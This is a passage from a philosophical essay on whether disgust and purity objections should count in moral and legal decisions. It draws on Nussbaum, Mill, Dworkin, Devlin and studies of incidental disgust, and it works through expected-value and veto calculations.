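In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that disgust expresses people's discomfort at being animals that decay and die. She thinks they relieve that discomfort by attributing filth and stench to some other group, which they can then keep at a distance. She contrasts disgust with anger, which rests on the thought that someone has done harm. Other people can examine that thought and find it false, but they can't do the same with a sense of contamination.

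People have often been revolted by conduct that was not wrong. In India, high-caste Hindus refused water that a Dalit had touched, and the practice outlasted the constitution of 1950, which abolished untouchability. Several American states banned interracial marriage until the Supreme Court struck down the bans in 1967. Only 4% of Americans told Gallup in 1958 that they approved of marriages between black and white people, compared with 94% in 2021. The psychologist Paul Cameron argued against same-sex marriage by describing, in revolting detail, the bodily fluids that gay men exchange. In *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray take this example from Nussbaum and point out that married heterosexuals exchange fluids too, which hardly anyone thinks immoral.

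A defender of Kass can reply that claims about harm have been misused just as badly. Cameron also claimed that homosexuality led to child molestation. But researchers can test and refute that claim, and nobody can do the same with nausea, which may take generations to fade.

A better reply is that Nussbaum's strongest examples concern revulsion towards groups of people. Someone appalled that builders dismantled a sacred moon isn't trying to keep a lower caste subordinate. The history of revulsion therefore counts less against objections to what people do with places. It counts more against revulsion at uploaded people or at servants like Otto, who would be new groups for others to look down on. Such revulsion could easily spread from the practice to the person, as the title of *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* suggests.

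### Disease and debunking

Nussbaum's examples show that disgust often misfires, and evolutionary theories may explain why. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, describe two leading accounts. One is that disgust grew out of the grimace with which people and rats expel bitter food, which may be poisonous. The other is that it evolved to help people avoid disease. Disgust can then spread by association. For example, sex with a corpse brings rotting flesh to mind even if the corpse carries no infection.

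Debunkers use these accounts to argue that revulsion is no evidence of right or wrong. Our ancestors would have recoiled from corpses and filth whether or not touching them was immoral. If we are equally likely to feel revulsion whether or not an act is wrong, the feeling should not make us more or less confident that the act is wrong. According to BioEdge, critics have ridiculed Kass's appeal to repugnance as a "yuck factor" that is irrational compared with a policy based on reason.

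The argument works best for acts that involve bodies, blood or decay. It does much less to explain objections to dismantling a moon, which carries no risk of infection. In the studies of mind uploading, people who were more afraid of germs did not condemn the scientist any more than others did. A critic who says she is disgusted may also not be nauseated. Landy and Goodwin note that people commonly use the word for something close to anger, which a theory about revulsion at rotten meat can't debunk. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Mancini, 2025) reports that researchers still disagree over whether "moral disgust" is more than a figure of speech.

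### Foul smells and bitter drinks

Some experiments seemed to give debunkers a more direct argument. If a bad smell makes people condemn an act more harshly, their condemnation depends partly on something irrelevant. Psychologists hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "take" or "often", sprayed the room with a fart smell, seated people at a filthy desk or showed them the toilet scene from the film *Trainspotting*. In each case the psychologists reported harsher moral judgements, though sometimes only among certain participants.

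Landy and Goodwin collected 50 such tests, 19 of them unpublished. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the disgusted group and the others, expressed in standard deviations.

| Tests included | Effect of disgust (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| 31 published | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| 19 unpublished | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for missing studies | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

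Even the uncorrected effect of 0.11 explains only 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements. It may also be too high, since someone seated at a filthy desk could judge more harshly out of annoyance with the experimenter. Disgust affected judgements of impure acts no more than judgements of other wrongs. In 13 further tests, disgust made people somewhat more critical of acts with nothing wrong with them (*d* = 0.21), but the unpublished tests again showed no significant effect.

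Bad smells and tastes seemed to affect moral judgment more than pictures did. In the best-known study of taste, by Kendall Eskine and two colleagues in 2011, 57 people drank something bitter, something sweet or water, and those who drank the bitter liquid judged wrongdoers far more harshly (*d* above 1). Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated it in 11 studies with a total of 1,137 people. They used a herbal tonic called Swedish Bitters, which participants rated 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness. Participants then judged six characters, including a man who eats his dead dog and a politician who takes bribes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average wrongness rating was 70.7 after the tonic, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. Statistical tests ruled out a difference as large as 0.3 standard deviations between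 the tonic and either other drink.

Other large studies had similar results. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* reports no direct effect in two samples totalling 1,412 people. In *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*, Jylkkä, Hyönä and Härkönen tested 87 people and then 510, and found substantial evidence that unrelated disgust does not affect moral ratings of either neutral or wrong acts.

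In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), participants put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those touching the vomit recommended harsher punishment for impure acts than for other wrongs. But in a separate experiment, those with a hand in ice water made the most severe judgements, so ordinary discomfort may matter more than disgust. People who are easily disgusted do tend to judge moral wrongs more harshly, but this may reflect a general tendency to make extreme judgements, since *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* (2017) reports that they also do so about competence and beauty.

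These results undercut the debunkers' experimental argument. If a foul taste doesn't make people condemn a politician, nobody has shown that nausea from an unrelated source produces purity objections. But the experiments don't rule out that revulsion at an act itself affects how people judge it.

They don't help Kass much either. People may feel revolted *because* they already think an act is wrong or, as Schein and colleagues believe, harmful. In that case, a judge who counted both their revulsion and their opinion would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

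### Whether welfare survives debunking

Natural selection also explains why people mind pain and love their children. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has influenced our values so thoroughly that they could match independent moral truths only by a remarkable coincidence. If she is right, anyone who discards revulsion because of its origins will have to discard many other values too.

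But the belief that suffering is bad has better support than revulsion does. A woman who burns her hand finds the pain bad as she feels it, without relying on an onlooker's reaction, and learning why animals evolved to feel pain doesn't make it any less bad for her. A person who feels revulsion, by contrast, is usually reacting to something outside herself and can easily be mistaken about it.

Her experience alone doesn't show that strangers ought to help her. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that impartial concern for everyone's welfare more probably comes from reasoning than from natural selection, which favours helping relatives and allies. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because kindness to strangers may have spread by improving people's reputations, just as shared reverence for a mountain may have spread by holding groups together.

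Explaining an intuition by its evolutionary origins, and doubting it for that reason, also threatens many particular intuitions about welfare. For example, people feel far more for a child drowning in front of them than for one dying abroad, and evolution explains this as easily as it explains disgust at corpses. But people learn that suffering is bad by experiencing it, as when they burn a hand, so this kind of debunking should lower their confidence in revulsion more than their confidence that suffering is bad. Neither that experience nor the debunking gives them a reason to believe that only welfare matters.

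### Acting on a one-in-ten chance

A judge who thinks a purity objection is probably mistaken may still want to allow for the chance that it is right. One method is to multiply the value of the practice on each moral view by the probability that the view is correct, then add the results. Philosophers call the total the practice's expected value under moral uncertainty.

Suppose cloning has become as safe as in vitro fertilisation, and a clinic wants to offer it to infertile couples. If purity is no concern, allowing the clinic to open is worth +10. If the purity view is right, allowing it is worth −50, even after counting the couples' happiness. Forbidding it is worth 0 on both views. If *p* is the probability that the purity view is right, the expected value of allowing the clinic is

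10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 10 − 60*p*.

If the judge thinks the objection has a 10% chance of being true, the expected value of allowing the clinic is +4, so she should allow it. At 20% the expected value is −2, so she should forbid it, even though she thinks the objection is four times as likely to be false as true. The break-even point is one in six, or about 17%.

The purity view is right about cloning only if some practices are wrong on grounds of purity and cloning is one of them. A judge who gives the first claim a 40% chance, and the second a 25% chance if the first is true, should put *p* at 10%. Estimating the two separately matters because people who believe in defilement disagree so much about what defiles.

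The decision can also depend on how reliable revulsion is. If learning that people are revolted doubles the starting odds of 1 to 9, *p* rises to 18% and the expected value falls to about −0.9. If it multiplies them by one and a half, *p* is 14% and the expected value is +1.4. Since disgust has a poor record and may only repeat a judgement people have already made, even the smaller multiplier seems generous. The −50 should also leave out the distress of people who hate the clinic, because whether to count that distress is a separate question.

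### Comparing the two scales

The calculation assumes that +10 and −50 are amounts of the same thing, and many philosophers doubt that they are. One view might measure value in years of happy life. The other might only rank acts, with cloning worse than scattering ashes on the Moon and better than cannibalism, and include no equivalent in happy years for any of them.

A person who held only the purity view would make the same choices if every value on that view were multiplied by ten. But the judge's total would change, because she adds those values to the ones from the rival view. If one unit on the purity view equals *k* units on the other, the break-even probability is 1 / (1 + 5*k*).

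| Value of one purity unit, in units of the other view (*k*) | Probability above which the judge should forbid cloning |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 2% |

A judge who is sure that *p* is 10% should therefore forbid the clinic if *k* is greater than 1.8 and allow it if *k* is smaller. Neither moral view specifies *k*. If a purity view gives violations infinite weight, no finite value of *k* will help.

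Some philosophers propose rescaling each view so that its values are equally spread out over the available options. With only two options, this makes the stakes equal on both views, so the judge follows whichever she thinks likelier. She would allow the clinic whenever she thinks the view against it is less than 50% likely to be right. Rescaling avoids the arbitrary choice of *k*, but it ignores that the decision may matter very little on one view and be catastrophic on the other. Others think that no fact settles how the scales compare, so the judge has no correct total to find.

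The judge might ask a critic who cares about both welfare and purity how much good the clinic would have to do before she would accept it. If she says six times as much as it does now, she is treating the violation as a loss of 60. Since the clinic's benefit is 10, its net value on her view is −50. This puts the two views' numbers on one scale, provided that a couple's happiness matters equally on both. That assumption is also open to dispute, since happiness might matter less on a view where other things matter too. If she says that no amount of good would be enough, the judge has no number to put in the calculation.

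## Deciding whether other people's disapproval counts as a cost

People who hate a cloning clinic because they think it defiles something may be mistaken, but their distress is real. A judge who thinks their objection is false, or can't tell whether it is, might still count that distress, because distress makes a life go worse on nearly any theory of welfare. The purity objection would then become an ordinary welfare cost, borne by the objectors.

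### Ten people and a thousand onlookers

Ten people in a town do something in private that their neighbours consider filthy. Each of the ten gains 50 units of welfare from it, and a thousand onlookers each lose 1 from knowing about it. The gains come to 500 and the losses to 1,000, so the total is −500, and a utilitarian who counts every pain would forbid the practice. If each onlooker lost only 0.4, the losses would be 400 and the total +100, and she would allow it. Gains and losses are equal when each onlooker loses 0.5.

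The ten people do the same thing in both cases, but whether they may continue depends on how upset their neighbours are and how many neighbours they have. If all eight billion people alive heard about it, an average loss of 0.00000007 per person would be enough to stop them.

Bernard Williams made this objection to utilitarianism by imagining a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a small minority lives among them is very disagreeable. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that no actual Nazis wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh the suffering. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that their wishes need not be intense, because with enough Nazis and few enough Jews in the example, weaker wishes would also outweigh it. Discounting the majority's feelings only raises the number of people needed. If the judge counts the onlookers' distress at a tenth,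 it takes 5,000 of them to cancel the gains instead of 500. Anyone who thinks the minority should be safe whatever the numbers has to give the majority's feelings no weight.

### Pork and polygamy

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) gave no weight to other people's disapproval. He argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. One of his test cases was a mostly Muslim country that bans pork. He treated the disgust behind the ban as genuine, noting that Muslims also think it wrong to drink wine but are not disgusted by it, whereas their aversion to pork is like an instinct. They also sincerely believe that God abhors the practice. Nor would the ban be religious persecution, he argued, since nobody's religion requires eating pork. Mill concluded that the only tenable objection to the ban is that the public has no business interfering with people's personal tastes.

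Mill reminded his Protestant readers that most Spaniards considered any non-Catholic worship a gross impiety, and that people all over southern Europe found married clergy disgusting. A Protestant who wants to ban whatever disgusts her but won't let Spaniards do the same must adopt what Mill called "the logic of persecutors" and say that she may persecute others because she is right, and that they may not persecute her because they are wrong.

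Another of Mill's examples is closer to the critic in the Milky Way. Mobs had driven the Mormons from their homes, and they had settled in a remote desert, where some of the men took several wives. A British writer proposed a "civilizade" to end this. Mill loathed polygamy and thought it violated his own principle of liberty because it restricted women's freedom. But he opposed using force and suggested sending missionaries instead. The wives had accepted their marriages, anyone could leave, the Mormons attacked no one, and people thousands of miles away had no complaint except that the practice scandalised them.

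Donner, in *Autonomy, Tradition, and the Enforcement of Morality*, objects that Mill took the wives' agreement at face value. Mill attacked his own society for making people conform, yet he didn't find it odd that young Mormon women all seemed to want the same kind of marriage. This is a good criticism, but it is made on the wives' behalf. Anyone who accepts it has a welfare or rights objection to polygamy and can make that objection without mentioning their own feelings about the practice.

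By Mill's standard, the critic in the Milky Way may send people to argue with the wireheads and check that they can leave, but her dismay doesn't entitle her to stop the wireheads.

### A Calvinist and his neighbour

Mill denied that a bigot's feelings about his neighbour's beliefs are on a par with the neighbour's own feelings about them, just as a thief's desire for a purse is not on a par with the owner's desire to keep it. The comparison is less helpful than it seems, since we side with the owner because we already think the purse is his, while the bigot disputes that a person's habits are his alone in the same way.

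Robert Paul Wolff wrote in *The Poverty of Liberalism* (1968) that the mere presence of a Catholic or a meat-eater may cause a devout Calvinist or a principled vegetarian "fully as much pain as a blow to the face". If the law protects the Calvinist from blows because they hurt, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also protect him from the presence of Catholics.

Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, replies that Mill never denied this kind of pain (the chapter is also online at The Victorian Web as *The Traditional Interpretation*). Ten reads Mill as ruling out certain *reasons* for interference, rather than protecting an area of life that affects nobody else. On this reading, Mill never counts people's dislike of an act, their disgust at it or their belief that it is wrong as a reason to stop it, however strongly they feel. The act's other effects can be reasons. Mill would punish a policeman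 for being drunk on duty, though he would not punish a man just for being drunk. If pornography caused sexual crimes, Mill would accept that as a reason to ban it, but he would not count most people's repugnance as a further reason.

A Calvinist's pain at having a Catholic neighbour comes from his disapproval and would stop if he changed his mind, whereas a blow to the face would hurt him whatever he believed about it. This difference is real, but a utilitarian has trouble using it to discount the Calvinist's pain, because pain that comes from an opinion can be just as painful as any other.

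Richard Wollheim argued that a utilitarian must add up pleasures and pains as if nobody yet had a moral attitude to the act. Otherwise, he said, an act could become wrong just because enough people felt strongly that it was. In reply, Ten argues that eating pork and banning pork are separate acts. Even if other people's distress can't make eating pork wrong, a ban would relieve that distress, and a utilitarian must count that relief when deciding whether to ban it. Wollheim also allowed the utilitarian to count immediate disgust, reasoning that it doesn't depend on a moral belief. Ten points out the odd result that a man who gags at his neighbour's dinner and can't say why would have a claim, while a man with a carefully reasoned moral objection would have none.

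Other utilitarians defend Mill's principle as a strict rule. Rolf Sartorius argued that if most interference in private conduct does more harm than good, and officials can't reliably pick out the exceptions, a total ban on interference will have the best results. But whoever chooses the rule must still count the onlookers' distress, and if it is strong enough, a rule that allows interference may have better results. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge who attacked Mill, followed Jeremy Bentham in also counting the pleasure people take in seeing those they hate suffer, and concluded that the law may punish gross vice for its own sake.

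Ten concludes that Mill's defence of liberty was not purely utilitarian, and he seems right. Someone who gives the onlookers' pain no weight must care about something besides total welfare, such as each person's authority over her own life. A strict welfarist who rejects the claim that pork is unclean must still count the distress of people who are upset when others eat it.

### Whether external preferences count some people twice

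Ronald Dworkin thought that a utilitarian could ignore external preferences, which are about what other people get. He distinguished these from personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity. A white applicant to a segregated law school has a personal preference if he wants it to stay segregated because that improves his own chances, and an external preference if he wants this because he despises black people.

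In Dworkin's best-known example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. He gave no figures, but suppose that 40 people want to swim and 50 want to see plays. Another 20 would use neither, but they approve of swimming and think the theatre immoral. On personal preferences alone, the theatre wins by 50 to 40. If the town also counts the other 20, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from somebody else's.

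But the town has counted 110 people once each, as H. L. A. Hart, Joseph Raz and later Ten objected. Hart added that leaving out the 20 would undercount them. Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase "double counting" only to summarise his argument, which is about equality. The theatregoers lose because other people think badly of how they spend their evenings, and Dworkin believed that a government which lets this decide the matter is not treating them as equals.

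Dworkin went further in the case of a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. A utilitarian counts everybody's preferences equally, and the Nazi's preference is that she should not. Dworkin thought it would be inconsistent for her to stay neutral about that preference. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions this. It argues that if the Nazi got his way in a utilitarian count, he would succeed because of the count and not because his theory was true, and that counting everyone equally would have undermined his theory. Chang adds that a utilitarian can think a theory false, and try to argue people out of it, while still counting the preferences of those who believe it. Dworkin's reasoning would also exclude the preferences of anyone with a political theory other than utilitarianism, including admirable egalitarians.

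External preferences needn't be hostile. Ten describes parents who would prefer a theatre for themselves but want a pool much more strongly for their children's sake. Dworkin's rule counts their mild wish for the theatre and ignores their strong wish for the pool, which seems unfair to them.

Dworkin's distinction identifies what is troubling about the thousand onlookers, who want to decide how ten other people live. Its implications for their distress are less clear. They would like the distress to stop, and that is a preference about their own lives. Dworkin could reply that they feel it only because of their external preference, but then he is excluding a pain because of where it comes from, as Mill did. The arithmetic can't justify that exclusion, so he needs the argument about equality.

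### Malice and disgust

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, preferred a narrower exclusion. He would exclude sadism, envy and malice but include people's love for their families and friends, so the parents' wish for a pool would count in full. He also set aside what he called moral preferences, which express a person's view of what would be best for society rather than what she wants for herself and those close to her.

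This works well against the Nazi and much less well for purity. The Calvinist may be fond of his Catholic neighbour and pray for her every night, so he is hardly malicious. Harsanyi would still exclude his belief that her worship is an abomination, because it is a moral view. But an onlooker who has no moral view, and simply feels sick at the thought of what the ten people do, seems to have an ordinary taste, which neither of Harsanyi's exclusions would remove. This gives the same odd result as Wollheim's, that the objector who offers the least reason for his objection gets the most weight.

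### Disapproval as a warning

Disapproval could also matter because ignoring it might damage the society. In 1957 a British government committee recommended that private homosexual acts between consenting men should no longer be a crime. The judge Patrick Devlin disagreed in a lecture two years later, arguing that a shared morality holds a society together and that the law may protect it as it protects the state against treason. He thought that deeply felt disgust that nobody has manufactured is a good sign that a practice has reached the limit of what the society can tolerate, but he did not propose adding up how unhappy people were.

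Patrick Devlin argued that a society can fall apart without a shared morality. On this view disapproval is evidence of a danger to everybody, which makes it a welfare objection. H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had no evidence for the danger, and compared the claim to the Emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality causes earthquakes. He added that a society may change its morality without falling apart. England partly decriminalised sex between men in 1967, and its society has not fallen apart.

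Hart argued that if people had a right to be protected from the distress of merely knowing that others do what they think wrong, the only freedom left would be to do things to which nobody seriously objects.

Devlin had a better argument about numbers. He accepted that one man who gets drunk every night at home may be no concern of the law, but asked what sort of society it would be if half the population did the same. Ten thinks this misunderstands Mill, who never held that some conduct is beyond the law whatever its effects. If mass drunkenness ruined families or emptied the factories, Mill could accept that as a reason to act. A critic of wireheading could likewise predict that if everybody did it, nobody would raise children or keep the power stations running. Her argument gets stronger as more people become wireheads, regardless of how many onlookers object.

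### Putting a price on disapproval

Economists call a cost that a deal imposes on outsiders an externality. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed used the word "moralisms" for externalities in which the cost is someone's unhappiness about what other people choose. In their example, Taney wants to sell a kidney, and Marshall, who is sensitive, is miserable when he sees people die because they sold one. Marshall could pay Taney not to sell, but in practice there are thousands of people like Marshall, and each will wait for the others to pay.

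When a factory's smoke harms thousands of neighbours, the state can estimate the damage and charge the factory for it. Calabresi and Melamed thought the state couldn't do this for "moralisms", the distress people feel at what others do, because there is no acceptably objective way to measure them. If a sale distresses people in this way, the state must therefore ignore their distress or, if it judges the distress great enough, forbid the sale. Calabresi and Melamed used this to help explain why the law bars people from selling some things at any price. They also warned that the stated reason for such a ban may conceal who benefits from it. For example, a ban on selling babies benefits couples who can adopt one free.

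The explanation plausibly describes how legislators behave, but it gives a judge little guidance. If nobody can measure the Marshalls' unhappiness, the judge cannot tell whether it exceeds what Taney would gain, and she may end up forbidding whatever she herself dislikes.

Economists have since tried to put a dollar value on such concerns. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, researchers working for the state asked Americans how much they would pay to prevent a similar spill. They estimated the total at about $2.8 billion, although most of the people surveyed would never visit the area. Richard Zerbe has argued that cost-benefit analysis should include any moral sentiment that people are willing to pay for. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who hold that only welfare matters, would count people's "tastes for fairness" along with their other tastes.

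A survey can put a figure on disapproval, but the figure depends on wealth, so a rich objector can outbid the ten practitioners. Chang also points out that an analyst who counts political and moral beliefs becomes in part a pollster. The analyst may have to make some people worse off to gratify others simply because their theory is popular, even though she thinks it false.

Kaplow and Shavell expect feelings to adapt. If the government refuses to satisfy a prejudice, people may lose it, which may raise welfare in the long run. Disapproval of marriage between black and white Americans did fade. But an official who added up everyone's distress in 1958, without knowing that it would fade, might well have kept the bans on these marriages. Chang objects that persecution would be wrong even if the majority's feelings never changed.

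### Exaggerated and cultivated distress

If distress can stop a practice, people who want to stop it have a reason to report more than they feel. Suppose each of the thousand onlookers loses 0.4, so the practitioners' gain of 500 exceeds the true loss by 100. An official asks the onlookers how much they suffer and accepts any answer up to 1. If 167 of them say 1 and the rest tell the truth, the reported losses just exceed 500 and the official forbids the practice. If she sets no upper limit, one person who claims a loss of 101 is enough to get it forbidden. The ten practitioners can exaggerate too, and then the decision depends on which side exaggerates more.

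The official can try to catch people who lie about their distress, but distress that people have cultivated is real. Suppose a preacher spends a year persuading the onlookers that the practice pollutes their children's town, and each of them now loses 0.6. The total is −100, so an honest official forbids the practice. The ban spares the onlookers even the 0.4 they each lost before he came, but the ten lose everything they gained from the practice. The town was better off by 100 when the onlookers felt only mild distaste and tolerated it. In the next town, the onlookers have worked to reduce their loss from 1 to 0.4, and as a result the practice they still dislike is allowed to continue.

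Devlin's condition that nobody should have manufactured the disgust would not help much in deciding which disapproval to count, because most people learned what to find disgusting as children, from adults who meant to teach them. Noise is different because an inspector can measure it and few people can train themselves to be hurt more by a drill.

### Onlookers who never find out

The ten might keep their practice secret. What that does to the total depends on the theory of welfare.

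| Theory of welfare | Loss to each onlooker who never learns | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0 | +500 |
| Preference satisfaction, counting every wish | Up to 1 | As low as −500 |
| Preference satisfaction, counting only wishes about one's own life | 0 | +500 |
| Objective list | 0 on the usual lists | +500 |

For a hedonist, keeping the practice secret solves the problem completely, provided the secret holds. If the probability that the onlookers find out is *q*, the expected total is 500 − 1,000*q*, so the practice is worth allowing as long as discovery is less likely than not.

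On the preference theory, people can lose without knowing it. Ten gives the example of someone who wants to be cremated. If her family cremates her, they satisfy her desire, though she experiences nothing. By the same reasoning, even if the ten people are never caught, they frustrate the onlookers' wish that nobody should do such things. How much secrecy helps depends on what the onlookers wanted. If each onlooker's whole loss of 1 comes from the frustration of that wish, secrecy changes nothing. If 0.6 of it comes from a wish not to be upset, secrecy removes that part, and the remaining loss of 0.4 each gives a total of +100.

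If the judge counts only people's wishes about their own lives, those who don't know what was done lose nothing. An objective list theorist could still count them as worse off by adding "living among decent people" to the list of things that make a life go well, but a judge should refuse to stretch "worse off" that far.

Like the former parishioner, the onlookers probably wouldn't accept secrecy as a remedy. If their distress were the whole cost, they should be glad to take a pill that made them forget the practice for good. A judge who counts their unhappiness as a cost addresses a different objection from the one they made, since the pill would remove their unhappiness while the practice continued.

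The objectors' distress is still bad for them, and the judge can consider it when deciding *how* a practice should continue. The ten could draw their curtains, and the nightclub could keep its posters off the street where the old congregation lives. These measures are small burdens, and they don't give anyone a reason to become more upset.

### Disapproval of cruelty

A rule that gives disapproval no weight also gives none to most people's hatred of cruelty. Dworkin accepted this. He thought the harm that cruelty does to a child counts, but the majority's belief that such cruelty is wrong does not.

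A judge usually doesn't need to count other people's disapproval, because she can count the harm to the victims. Suppose ten men gain 50 each from watching two dogs fight, and each dog loses 300. The total is −100, so she can forbid the fight without considering the neighbours' disapproval. If each dog loses only 200, the total is +100. Counting the disapproval of a thousand neighbours as a loss of 0.4 each would lower it to −300, so in this case leaving out disapproval seems to protect the dogfight.

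That sum went wrong because it counted the men's pleasure in the fight at full value, not because of the neighbours. Harsanyi's rule leaves out pleasure in another's suffering, and without that pleasure the total is −400. A judge who ignored disgust but still counted cruel pleasures would be worse than one who counted everything. If the men say that they enjoy the sport and not the pain, they should be just as happy with a fight in which the dogs feel nothing. If they aren't, the judge can disregard their pleasure for the same reason that she disregards the neighbours' disgust.

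Excluding other people's disapproval does real damage when the calculation also omits a victim. If legislators in a slave state counted only the interests of free people, the abolitionists' dismay would have been the only consideration in the slaves' favor. Counting it might have done some good, but it would also have made the slaves' freedom depend on how many abolitionists there were and how distressed they felt. The proper correction is to count the slaves' own interests. Other people's horror often alerts a judge that the calculation leaves somebody out, so she should treat it as a reason to check for missing victims, even if she gives it no weight as a cost.

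Wolff compared the vegetarian with the Calvinist because both may be equally pained by how a neighbour lives. If the judge ignores the pain of both, the vegetarian loses very little, because he can still ask her to count what happens to the animals. The Calvinist would have to show that Catholic worship is bad for Catholics or wrong in itself.

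## Deciding whether a purity objection may forbid a practice

Even if the Calvinist shows that Catholic worship is wrong in itself, he still has to show that it is wrong enough to forbid, since people can think an act wrong without wanting a law against it. But people who object to sacrilege often want the practice to end entirely. Nygren objected to any human remains on the Moon, so sending half as many would not have met his objection.

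### Where a veto comes from

The simplest way to turn an objection into a veto is to give the violation infinite weight, so that no number of lives saved could make up for it. Another way is to give purity what philosophers call lexical priority over welfare, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. The judge compares how much defilement two plans involve and considers welfare only if they tie.

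A veto can also be procedural, meaning that somebody has the right to block a decision whether or not their reasons are good. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block most of its resolutions without giving a reason, and can also choose not to. But a person who claims that a practice is absolutely wrong cannot make it acceptable by withdrawing the objection, because if ashes defile the Moon, they do so even if Nygren allows them.

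A sacred value is one its holder refuses to trade. That refusal is a fact about him and does not give him a veto, just as a collector who refuses to sell a stamp at any price gains no say over other people's stamps.

### A one-in-a-trillion chance

In the case of the cloning clinic, allowing it was worth +10 if purity is no concern and −50 if the purity view is right. If the −50 becomes minus infinity, the expected value of allowing the clinic is

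10(1 − *p*) − ∞ × *p* = −∞

for every *p* above zero. A judge who gives the purity view one chance in a trillion must therefore forbid the clinic, and would have to do so even if it cured every disease. Better evidence doesn't help her. It could lower *p* to one in a trillion trillion, but evidence almost never lowers a probability to exactly zero.

The same reasoning applies to any other view that assigns infinite values. Suppose the judge also gives one chance in a trillion to the view that keeping willing parents childless is infinitely wrong. Forbidding the clinic then also has an expected value of minus infinity, so the two options tie, even if she thinks one view is a billion times more likely than the other. If opening the clinic were infinitely good on the second view, the expected value of opening it would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

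Lexical priority avoids these ties, because the judge can compare how likely each option is to defile something. But it can require great sacrifices to avoid tiny risks. Suppose an ambulance can take a road beside a sacred burial mound, where it has one chance in a million of skidding onto the graves. A longer road avoids the mound but cuts the patient's chance of survival from 90% to 60%. If avoiding defilement always comes first, the driver must take the longer road. Over a million such journeys, this would prevent about one accident at the mound, but about 300,000 more patients would die.

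Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny probabilities of enormous stakes settle every decision. This problem may not trouble a believer who is certain that the mound is holy, but it does affect anyone who is unsure and has to decide how far to defer to her.

The judge could ignore any probability below some limit, such as 1%. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith explained in 2006 why this is awkward for absolute prohibitions. Suppose two moons each have an independent 0.6% chance of being holy. The risk of sacrilege in dismantling either one is below the limit, but the risk in dismantling both is about 1.2%. The judge would have to allow each project on its own but forbid the two together, so whether the builders could dismantle both moons would depend on whether they described the work as one project or two.

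Religious codes that take the sacred very seriously don't usually give infinite weight to every sacred rule. Jewish law treats the Sabbath as holy but requires people to break it to save a life. Only a few acts, including idolatry and murder, remain forbidden even when a person would have to commit them to save her own life.

### Thirty groups and twenty uses

A single veto may be tolerable, but other people will want one too. Suppose a region has 20 possible uses, and each of *n* groups independently condemns 3 of them. Each use has a 17 in 20 chance of not being condemned by any given group, so the expected number that no group condemns is 20 × 0.85ⁿ.

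| Number of groups with a veto | Uses left if the groups choose independently | Uses left if they all condemn the same three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 17 |
| 19 | 0.9 | 17 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 17 |

With 30 groups, there is only about a one in seven chance that any use remains permissible, even though each group accepts 85% of the uses. Any uses that remain aren't necessarily good, since they may remain only because nobody cares about them.

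Real groups don't choose what to forbid independently. Almost all of them condemn cannibalism, and that overlap leaves more options open than independent choices would. But groups can also disagree in ways that leave fewer options open. If an environmentalist vetoes settling the cosmos and a utilitarian vetoes leaving it barren, neither option is allowed, and settling half of it would violate both prohibitions.

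Inventing new uses increases the number that no group condemns, if each group condemns a fixed share of them. With 1,000 uses and 30 groups, no group would condemn seven or eight of them. But a group that condemns any alteration of a planet will also condemn every new alteration.

If the vetoes are procedural and everyone uses them, things stay as they are. If the environmentalist and the utilitarian can each block the other's plan for the cosmos, it stays barren, and the environmentalist gets what she wants without persuading anybody. From the middle of the seventeenth century, Poland-Lithuania had a similar rule, which let any deputy end a session of parliament and cancel everything the session had passed. Only one parliament passed any laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III. Foreign powers that wanted the country weak could block its laws by bribing a single deputy.

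### Whether welfare vetoes do any better

Giving a welfare objection infinite weight causes the same trouble. Someone who thinks no good could outweigh torture, or even the slightest risk of it, must oppose founding any settlement, because every settlement has some chance of ending in torture.

If everyone made worse off by a practice had a veto, vetoes would multiply too. When a new bakery takes customers from an old one, the old baker is worse off, but if the town closes the new bakery, its owner is worse off. Both bakers would have a veto, so the town could neither allow the new bakery nor close it.

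A welfare veto works much better if it forbids only torturing or enslaving people. Everyone can obey it at the same time, since refraining from torture never involves torturing someone else. Most groups would also condemn the same acts, which is the case in the table's favourable column. If the veto belongs to the victim, the number of vetoes depends on how many people the practice hurts, not on how many hear about it.

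This advantage comes from the prohibition's narrowness, not its concern with welfare. One person may condemn settling the cosmos to prevent suffering, and another may condemn leaving it barren because of the happy lives it could hold. Both object on welfare grounds, and enforcing both objections would forbid everything. A purity veto over a few named craters would leave nearly everything permitted. But the prohibition has to stay narrow, and a purity veto is easier to expand than a ban on torture, because anyone can declare another crater holy, while it is hard to invent victims of torture.

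### Prude and Lewd

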